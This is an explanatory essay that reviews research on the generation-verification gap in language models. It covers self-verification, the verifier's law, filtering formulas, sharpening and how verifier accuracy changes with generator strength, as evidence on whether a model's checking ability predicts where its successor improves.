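# Does a Model's Ability to Verify Answers Predict Where Its Successor Will Improve?

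## The prediction and the terms needed to test it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can both produce answers and judge existing ones, and it may be much better at judging than at producing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave several models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with a single solution. Qwen-2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, filled in the grid correctly in about 9% of its attempts. Without retraining the model or showing it any solutions, the researchers then had it grade its own attempts and discarded the ones it rated poorly. About 26% of the remaining attempts were correct.

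So the model had some ability to recognise a good grid that did not show in the grids it wrote, though most of the grids it accepted were still wrong. Developers now improve models largely by having them generate many answers, checking the answers, and training on those that pass. If a model can pick out good answers that it seldom produces, those answers can serve as training examples, and its successor should produce good answers more often. The prediction is therefore that a model's successor will improve on tasks where the model recognises good answers better than it writes them.

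The rule would be very useful if it held, because people outside a laboratory could test an existing model to predict where the next one will improve, before they can test the next one itself. But "recognises", "improve" and "successor" each have more than one meaning, and a result that supports the rule under one set of meanings may be irrelevant under another.

### Generating, checking and training

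A language model writes its answer piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from the continuations to which it gives a high probability. This is called sampling, and because of it the model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. If each attempt at a puzzle has a 9% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of including a correct answer. Both figures describe the same model, which can solve the puzzle but rarely does so in a single attempt.

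The base model is the model before the training stage under discussion. It is often a model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Song and colleagues used such models because later training would have confounded their measurements.

The training relevant to the forecast repeats three steps. First, the model, acting as the generator, samples many answers to each problem; Song and colleagues drew 128. Second, a verifier accepts, rejects or scores each answer. The verifier may be a model or an external checker, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a program that checks formal proofs. When a model judges its own answers, this is called self-verification. Third, the developer updates the model. The developer can train it to imitate only the accepted answers,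 or use reinforcement learning, which treats the verdict as a reward and makes highly rewarded answers more probable. When an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025 that RLVR had become "the de facto new major stage" of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

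Song and colleagues identify three ways the loop can fail. The sampled answers may not vary in quality, which leaves nothing to choose between. The verdicts may not carry information about which answers are good. And training may not get the updated model to reproduce the quality of the selected answers.

Two rates describe how informative the verdicts are. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Both are needed because a verifier that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%, so its verdicts don't help tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Rejecting correct answers wastes the effort spent generating them, while accepting incorrect ones puts errors into the training data.

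### Checkability, verification skill and the gap

Three measurements could serve as the predictor in the forecast. Checkability is how easily and reliably anyone can check an answer to the task, by any means available. It is a property of the task and the tools around it, and a developer could assess it without running a model. Verification skill is how accurately the current model judges answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained by using a verifier's judgements to filter or reweight a generator's answers, before any retraining. When Qwen-2 72B verified its own Sudoku answers, the gap was 17 percentage points, with accuracy rising from 9% to 26%.

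Song and colleagues' figures for three sizes of Qwen-2 show how easily these measurements can diverge. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The trivia questions come from Natural Questions, a standard test, and the gaps reported for them use the better of two filtering rules.

| Qwen-2 model | Sudoku, correct | Sudoku, gap (points) | Trivia, correct | Trivia, gap (points) |
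|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

A few lines of code can check a four-by-four Sudoku grid, whichever model filled it in, so the task is as checkable as it can be. Yet the 7B model gained nothing from grading its own grids and had no useful skill at checking them. Song and colleagues suspect that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that pretraining text contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same gap between checkability and a model's skill at checking on three reasoning and planning tasks. Models that criticised and revised their own solutions often did worse than if they had kept their first guess, but letting a model guess many times and having a sound program pick out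 a correct guess worked well.

Those models are old now. Newer ones judge such puzzles far better but show the same weakness on harder material. *QED* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that writes proofs for open mathematical problems. The system first used one frontier model, in separate calls, both to write proofs and to verify them. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the system was changed to use a more independent verifier.

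Verification skill can also be high where the gap is close to zero. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and approves all its own answers. Its verdicts are right 95% of the time, but filtering by them changes nothing. Some real models come close to this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers tended to be more accurate verifiers but did not gain more from filtering their own answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models, among the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the measured gap is small because the models have already used their verification skill in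 producing the answers.

A model can be better at judging answers than at producing them even when there is no easy way to check the answers, such as when no answer key can settle which of two paragraphs is better written. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this aesthetic gap from factual and computational gaps, and cites evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

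In the table, no model gains even one point by filtering its own trivia answers. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so judging adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to accept the true statement and reject a false one before they could supply the answer themselves. However, Davidson and colleagues gave the models the right answer to judge, while Song and colleagues could filter only what the model had written. If a model never writes the right answer, filtering cannot select it. The ability to recognize correct answers can therefore contribute to the training loop only when the model's samples include them at least occasionally.

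### Which improvement, and in which successor

Predicting a successor's level, or how well it will do on a task, is different from predicting its gain, or how much it will improve on the current model. Level is easier to predict because a model that does well on a task today will usually have a successor that does well on it too. Any measurement that rises with current ability will therefore seem to predict level. Lu and colleagues found that good solvers are accurate verifiers, so verification skill is one such measurement, and it could predict level fairly well without predicting gain at all.

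A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it verifies. Song and colleagues therefore also compute a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. With a suitable method of verification, the relative gap on mathematics problems grew steadily with the computing power used for pretraining, but the gap in percentage points did not. Anyone who forecasts gain therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

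The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more general objection, that benchmark scores can rank models but a small step in score may correspond to a large jump in real ability, or the reverse. If so, comparing a five-point gain in coding with a five-point gain in law means very little. The objection doesn't affect the ranking of models on a single test, or a forecast that one test's score will rise. But it makes a forecast of where a successor will improve most harder to defend, because that forecast compares gains across tasks.

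"Successor" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same model after one more round of generating, checking and training, or it can mean the developer's next release. In the first case little else changes, so an improvement can be traced to the loop with some confidence. The next release may also bring new pretraining, new data and far more computing power. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the laboratories, to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A release can therefore improve on a task where its predecessor had no gap, because someone bought the training material. Chess may be an example. A summary of an interview with Karpathy, which MarketNews reposted, suggests that GPT-4 may have improved at chess because much more chess data was added.

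New data could make the forecast come true even without filtering. Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the facts with the least coverage, the models could neither produce nor recognise the right figure. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could do both. This pattern suggests that a successor trained on more data about a subject may well recall facts that the current model only recognises. But when the researchers went on to train their smaller models on unrelated facts, the gap between recognition and recall reopened, because the ability to produce the earlier answers collapsed while the ability to recognise them declined slowly. A gap measured only once may therefore reflect either learning or forgetting.

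### The verifier's law

The best-known forecasts of this family concern checkability alone. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

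1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the true quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

Sudoku, one of Wei's examples, easily meets the first four conditions. It doesn't meet the fifth, because a grid is either right or wrong, although Wei notes that averaging these results over many examples gives a graded score. He argues that the law holds because fast, reliable checks let training take many steps quickly, each with a strong signal. People can make some tasks easier to check. An answer key lets anyone mark a hard competition problem, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Other tasks are hard to make checkable in this way, and a few take longer to check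 than to do.

Karpathy made a similar argument that autumn in *Verifiability*, a post that Willison quoted on 16 November 2025. He reasons that the best guide to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as explicit rules. For AI, he says, the "most predictive feature" is whether someone can verify the result. The model must be able to practise, so the environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). A programming exercise meets all three conditions, but running a company for a year doesn't because it can't be restarted from scratch.

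None of these conditions concerns how well the model itself judges answers, because a model with no verification skill can still learn from an external checker. The two forecasts can therefore disagree. For Qwen-2 7B on Sudoku, Wei's law predicts improvement, since a program can check the model's grids and about 2% of them are already correct, but the model's self-verification gap is zero, which predicts no improvement. For prose style, the gap predicts improvement if the model prefers better writing than its own, while Wei's law predicts slow progress because there is no objective check.

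Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Wei himself notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that one that did not would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-check tasks are therefore mostly missing from the record, and the list of solved benchmarks would look much the same if AI had improved equally at everything. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tests AI on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, also lists the restriction to easily graded tasks among the reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. Wei's greatest public example of exploiting easy verification is Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches by guess and check for a solution to one particular problem,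 such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. Finding that solution does not by itself make the next model better at anything.

Testing the law requires a comparison with tasks that are hard to check, and a little of that evidence appeared in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is itself a test of verification skill,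 in a field without an answer key.

These results fit Wei's and Karpathy's view, but they measure a model's level of ability, and a model that is poor at judgement may still be improving at it quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) does make a claim about gain, describing a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its first evidence, however, is also about level at one moment: expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat the test with later models. On Epoch's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, the leading models now earn 65% of the available marks. An earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers to hand over his own job had failed on every task. The two attempts used different tasks and marking, so they can't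 be used to calculate a rate of progress, but they give little reason to think that models have stopped improving at work that lacks an automatic check.

Commercial effort also complicates the comparison. In April 2026, Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026) gave two reasons for the dramatic progress in coding: programs can be tested automatically, and coding is so valuable to business customers that the largest part of the laboratories' staff works on improving it. Coding alone therefore cannot show how much of the progress is due to automatic testing and how much to staffing.

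## How a verifier's selections raise a generator's accuracy

Training on the answers a verifier selects improves the generator, while filtering alone leaves it unchanged. The size of the gain depends on the generator's accuracy as well as the verifier's skill, so the same verifier can produce a large gain with one generator and almost none with another.

### One round, step by step

In the training round that Song and colleagues describe, the verifier's score for an answer may be a mark from 1 to 10, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or the probability that a model assigns to the word "Correct". A rule then converts scores into weights. In rejection sampling, an answer gets a weight of 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for moving too far from its previous version, the weight grows exponentially with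 the score, so low-scoring answers become less likely but don't disappear.

Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the reweighted distribution. It shows how often each answer would come up if someone sampled from the generator and let the verifier do the selecting. Writing J for average accuracy over a set of problems, the generation-verification gap is

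gap = J(reweighted generator) − J(generator)

Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each problem and then average the results. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% on a problem gives a relative gap of one half, as does a rise from 20% to 60%.

The developer then trains the model to imitate the reweighted distribution. The imitation is never perfect. If the successor (here the same model after one round) ends up within ε of the reweighted distribution's accuracy, then

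J(successor) − J(generator) ≥ gap − ε

This holds because selection raises accuracy by the gap, and imperfect imitation loses at most the update error, ε. With a gap of 17 percentage points and an update error of 5, the successor must improve by at least 12 points. If the gap were only 3 points with the same error, the bound would not guarantee any improvement, so a small gap is a poor basis for a forecast even when it is real.

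The bound also assumes that both accuracies are measured on the same kind of problem, so it gives no guarantee about other tasks. A successor can also do better than the reweighted distribution for reasons unrelated to verification. When Song and colleagues trained two Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics, accuracy after the first round exceeded the starting accuracy plus the gap because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. Someone who compared only the scores before and after training would have credited that improvement to the verifier.

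### The gain on a single problem

Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. The verifier accepts 240 of the correct answers and 210 of the wrong ones. Of the 450 accepted answers, 53% are correct, compared with 30% of all the answers.

In general, let p be the generator's accuracy on the problem, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. A share pT of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). Subtracting p and simplifying gives

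gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

For one problem and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this is the gap that Song and colleagues define. Two of their three conditions for improvement appear in it as factors. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the answers vary in quality, and is zero if they are all right or all wrong. The factor T − F measures how informative the verdicts are. It is zero when the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and negative when it accepts incorrect ones more often, in which case filtering lowers accuracy. The third condition, a faithful update, enters afterwards through ε.

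The table applies the formula to one verifier, with T = 0.8 and F = 0.3, and three generators.

| Generator's accuracy, p | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 12% | 7 | 8% |
| 30% | 45% | 53% | 23 | 33% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 6 | 60% |

Verification skill is the same in every row, but the gain ranges from 6 points to 23. At 5% accuracy, the generator gives nineteen wrong answers for every correct one, and the verifier still accepts seven wrong answers for every correct one. At 90%, only a tenth of the answers are wrong, so filtering has little room to help. The gain peaks at 24 points when p = √F / (√T + √F), which is about 38% for this verifier. Predicting how much filtering will help therefore requires knowing the generator's starting accuracy, p, as well as T and F.

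The relative gain, by contrast, always rises with the generator's accuracy when T and F are fixed. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap on mathematics grows with the computing power used for pretraining. Some of that growth could occur because larger models are better at producing answers, even if they were no better at judging them.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, so the improvement depends on the ratio of the two rates, and their difference can be misleading. Suppose a second verifier accepts only 51% of correct answers but just 1% of wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, both verifiers would score 75%. With the generator that is right 5% of the time, however, the first raises accuracy to 12% and the second to 73%. On hard problems, a low false positive rate therefore matters far more than a good overall score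 for verification. But the second verifier accepts fewer than 4% of the generator's answers, so the developer has to generate many more.

T and F also depend on whose answers the verifier is checking. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the original tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, whose mistakes were harder to catch. The formula could therefore overstate the gain for a future generator if T and F were measured on the current generator's answers.

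### What more samples can and cannot add

The formula gives the accuracy of an answer once the verifier has accepted it. A user with a limited number of attempts may not get that far. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when the user draws N samples, picks at random among those that pass, and counts it as a failure if none does:

success = accuracy of accepted answers × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

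Here, s is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For the generator with 5% accuracy and the first verifier, success with one sample is 4%. This is lower than the 5% without a verifier because the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers and the generator gets no second attempt. Iyengar found the same effect when an AI model checked a software agent's fixes. With a single attempt, filtering lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

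With ten samples, success rises to 12% and stays there. More samples can't raise it above the accuracy of the accepted answers, because they add both correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Pass@k keeps climbing, to 40% at ten samples and 99% at a hundred. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, showed a similar gap on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

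Some researchers call this remaining shortfall the "generation-verification gap". *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. In the ten-sample example that would be 28 points, while the gap as Song and colleagues define it, which is the gain from selection, is 7. A better verifier shrinks the shortfall and enlarges the gain, so a large published "gap" can mean that verification works well or badly, depending on the definition.

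### Why averages over many problems mislead

Benchmarks contain problems of very different difficulty, and putting average figures into the formula can badly overstate the gain. Take an easy problem that a generator gets right 90% of the time and a hard one that it gets right 10% of the time, with T = 0.8 and F = 0.3 for both. Out of 1,000 answers to each, the verifier accepts the following:

| Problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
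|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 720 | 30 | 96% |
| Hard | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Both, pooled | 800 | 300 | 73% |

Someone who needs an answer to each problem, and resamples until one passes, will be right 96% of the time on the easy problem and 23% of the time on the hard one. The average is 59%, a gain of 9 points over the unfiltered accuracy of 50%. The pooled figure shows a gain of 23 points because filtering also changes the mix of problems, with the easy one supplying 750 of the 1,100 accepted answers.

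The same issue arises in training. A developer who collects these accepted answers has a dataset that is 73% correct, but a successor that imitated it perfectly would still answer the hard problem correctly only 23% of the time.

The verifier gain that Lu and colleagues report could contain this error, because they calculate it from accuracy and acceptance rates over a whole dataset. They checked it against actual resampling for 144 pairs of generator and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Predicted and actual gains correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. But the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were doubled, so it supports using the measure to rank pairs of models but is much weaker evidence of how many points a given pair will gain.

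Iyengar measured how large such errors can be. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Averaging the verifier's error rates also makes predictions inaccurate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar forecast the benefit of consulting AI judges nine times per answer instead of once, with 16 samples per question. The forecast based on average error rates was 7.3 points, but the actual benefit was 3.3. A forecast based on each question's own rates was accurate.

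### Sharpening: moving selection into the model

When a model filters its own answers, it receives no outside information. Training on those answers therefore can't create information that the model didn't already contain, which follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the model still improves because ordinary sampling makes poor use of the information it contains. Training moves probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highly, which they call sharpening. Afterwards, a single sample can match what used to take many samples and a selection step, so the developer does the search once, during training, instead of for every question.

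In their mathematics, an answer's rating is the probability that the model gives to the complete answer. Selecting by this rating can favor different answers than sampling does, even though the model already samples according to its probabilities, because it writes one piece at a time and the most likely opening need not lead to the most likely complete answer. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer can be intractable.

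Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. They then trained models on the selected answers. On MATH, a single sample from the retrained Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was 19% more accurate than the answer the original model gave by choosing the most likely token at each step. On easier school problems, the improvement was about 2%. The experiment is good evidence that training can build the benefit of selection into a model, but weak evidence of how much of it a model usually gains, because they chose combinations where selection already worked well and reported the best point in each training run.

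Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out when sharpening helps. Sharpening raises the probability of every answer to some power and rescales the results. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, a power of four turns these into 84% and 16%, which raises accuracy if the first answer is right and lowers it if the second is. They prove that, as the power increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and the logarithm of its probability. For right-or-wrong tasks, accuracy therefore rises if correct answers have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the difference between these averages the self-reward gap. The numerator of the gain formula, p(1 − p)(T − F), is also a covariance,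 between an answer being correct and the verifier accepting it.

Tomihari and Sato also tested whether a trained model keeps the benefit. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 500 problems from MATH:

| How the answer was produced | Original model | Model trained on sharpened answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 68.3% | 72.2% |
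| Slow sampling from the sharpened distribution | 71.4% | – |
| Most probable of four low-temperature answers | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Slow sampling raised the original model's accuracy by about 21 points. Training on such answers to 500 other problems kept about 14 of those points under ordinary sampling, leaving an update error of about 7. But low-temperature sampling, which favours more likely tokens at each step and takes no extra compute, already gave the original model most of the benefit. When both models could choose the most probable of four answers, training added only about one point. We would expect this result if training mainly moves selection into the model.

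*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) extends the argument to reinforcement learning. Its slow sampling method, applied to a base model without training or a checker, matched and sometimes beat a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, are more critical of the method, though their results still fit the broader account. They found that practical versions of it don't reach the sharpened distribution, and that keeping high-probability answers recreates most of the gains. When they trained models to match the distribution more closely, one model improved and another barely did. Sharpening makes a model better at producing whatever its rating favours, including the rating's mistakes, and a third model collapsed into very short answers because these tend to have higher total probability.

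### How high the ceiling is

A model that relies on its own verdicts can at best learn to give the answers it already rates highest. This sharpening makes it wrong more often on questions where its top-rated answer is wrong. An external checker removes this limit because its verdicts add information the model lacked. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, accuracy rises from p among all answers to 1 among accepted ones, a gain of 1 − p, for any p above zero.

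At p = 0, however, even a perfect checker has nothing correct to accept. Very small values of p have nearly the same effect in practice. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 128 samples have only a 12% chance of including a correct answer. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this limit for self-training. In the worst case, a method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities needs more samples the rarer the target answer is. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can need far fewer samples, given strong assumptions about the model. The target is still the answer to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

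Repeating the round could raise accuracy much further. If T and F stayed constant, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by T/F, and even the generator that starts at 5% would approach 100%. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion in its analysis of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rises when T exceeds F and falls when F exceeds T, and the checker's errors otherwise affect only the speed. Its programming experiments showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning, but with artificial errors added to the checker's verdicts.

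Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. In the extreme case, a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. One perfect round then removes every answer the verifier rejects, and all the remaining answers pass. T and F are then both 1, so the next round gains nothing. This is one reason to expect self-training to stall after a few rounds, as it does in practice.

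These limits apply to each problem separately, and a successor may do better if what it learns on one problem helps with another. It could then occasionally solve a problem that the original model never solved, which would give the next round correct answers to select. Song and colleagues consider such transfer possible but saw no sign of it in their experiments, where only formatting produced extra gains. Talwar and colleagues found that mild sharpening raised pass@k at large k, probably by making the model more likely to produce correct solutions that it had rarely sampled before. So a successor can solve more problems than today's model, even when both get the same large number of attempts.

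## Verification skill measured across models and tasks

Researchers have measured verification skill and the gains from filtering on dozens of models, and their results seem to conflict. Larger models gained more from checking their own work in one set of experiments, but the strongest models gained almost nothing in another.

### Base models checking their own answers

Song and colleagues tested base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, each model judged each of its own answers once. The researchers tried several ways of asking for a judgement. In one, the model wrote a short justification and gave a mark from 1 to 10, and answers marked 8 or higher passed. In another, the model gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and they kept the 30% of answers to each question that had the highest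 probability of being judged "Correct".

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap with marks (points) | Relative gap with marks | Gap with one-word verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 4.6 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 6.1 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 4.7 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 2.4 |

When verification uses marks, the relative gap rises with every step up in model size, but the gap in points stops rising after the 1.5B model. The room for improvement shrinks from 51 points at 1.5B to 18 at 72B, so a gain of two or three points becomes a larger share of it. But even a constant gain may take more skill if better models make subtler mistakes.

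The relative gap does not always rise with model size. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap with marks fell from 6.9% for the 4B model to 5.5% for the 7B model, then rose to 15% for the 72B model. Among models with further training after pretraining, two Qwen series showed no upward trend. A Llama-2 series did, but it had only three models.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because judging an answer requires a minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. This fits the results with marks, where the smallest models gained almost nothing, but it fits the results with one-word verdicts less well. With one-word verdicts, the 0.5B model in the table gained 4.6 points, about twice as much as the 72B model. Qwen-1.5 14B, though much larger than the 0.5B model, lost 2 points with one-word verdicts but gained 1.7 with marks, so even the sign of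 a model's gap can depend on how the researchers ask for a judgment.

Different methods also catch different mistakes. For Qwen-2 1.5B, a stricter version of the one-word method added 5.3 points and marks added 2.8, but keeping only the answers that passed both checks added 7.7. A published gap is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a model's judgement could contribute, and the absence of a gap may be due to a poor prompt.

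On four-by-four Sudoku, large size was necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points, Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5, and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, while Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B each lost a little under one point. The four models other than Qwen-2 72B solved only 1–2% of the puzzles before filtering.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

When each model checks its own answers, the generator and the verifier change together from one model to the next. Song and colleagues separated the two by having models of different sizes judge each other's answers. The generation-verification gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger.

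Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied why verification performance varies. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems (a lower true positive rate), but their success at catching wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues traced the drop to how verifiers check answers. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they may reject a correct answer if their own solution is wrong. In 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its written reasoning contained a mistake in solving the problem.

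The generator's strength mainly affected the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both generators answered the same problems, so problem difficulty can't explain the gap. Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach an answer. When strong models are wrong, they make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which leaves fewer visible signs of error.

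The difference greatly affects filtering. If each generator gets a problem right half the time and Qwen2.5-72B accepts every correct answer, filtering with these false positive rates would raise Llama's accuracy to 76% but Qwen3's only to 55%. A better verifier may not help much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers of a strong generator's mathematics answers, and neither added more than about 10 points.

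Filtering can narrow the accuracy gap between models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

To compare verification skill across releases, evaluators must decide whose answers the models should judge. If each new model judges its own answers, its score may fall even though its skill has improved, because its mistakes have become harder to spot. If all models judge one fixed set, their scores are comparable, but a set from older generators will make the newest models look better at checking than they are on the answers that matter for their own training.

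Zhou and colleagues also compared how well models solve problems with how well they verify answers. Over all problems, the two rose together in a nearly straight line, as one would expect if verification skill were just another sign of general ability. Within narrow bands of difficulty the picture changed:

- On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were not always better verifiers. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as verifiers (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected).
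- On problems of medium difficulty, solving and verifying rose together closely, with correlations above 0.9.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification scores differed by about 10 points.

Verification skill helps forecast improvement only if it adds information beyond the accuracy score. It adds little on medium-difficulty problems and the most on easy ones, where models have almost no room left to improve.

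### A model's own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues had 21 post-trained models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Averaged over nine benchmarks, filtering answers by these judgments helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged another family's. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The filtering results are based on verifier gain, a metric that ranks pairs of models more reliably than it predicts how much filtering helps.

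Lu and colleagues suspect that models favour solutions that resemble their own. To test this, they converted solutions from 12 models into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one model accepted from the other. For models from different families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains from filtering.

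Checking answers by solving the problem again could produce this pattern. Suppose a verifier accepts an answer only if it matches the verifier's own new solution. It then accepts each answer with the same probability that it would give that answer itself. If it is judging its own work, this filtering sharpens the distribution by squaring each answer's probability. Sharpening helps where the model already favours the right answer and does harm where it favours a wrong one. A model from another family tends to make different mistakes, so its attempt adds information that a second attempt by the generator lacks.

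Part of the contrast may come from the generators' strength rather than their similarity to the judge. When one of the strongest models judges other families, many of the answers come from generators weaker than itself, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators' mistakes are easier to spot. Comparing families of equal strength would show how much of the effect comes from similarity alone.

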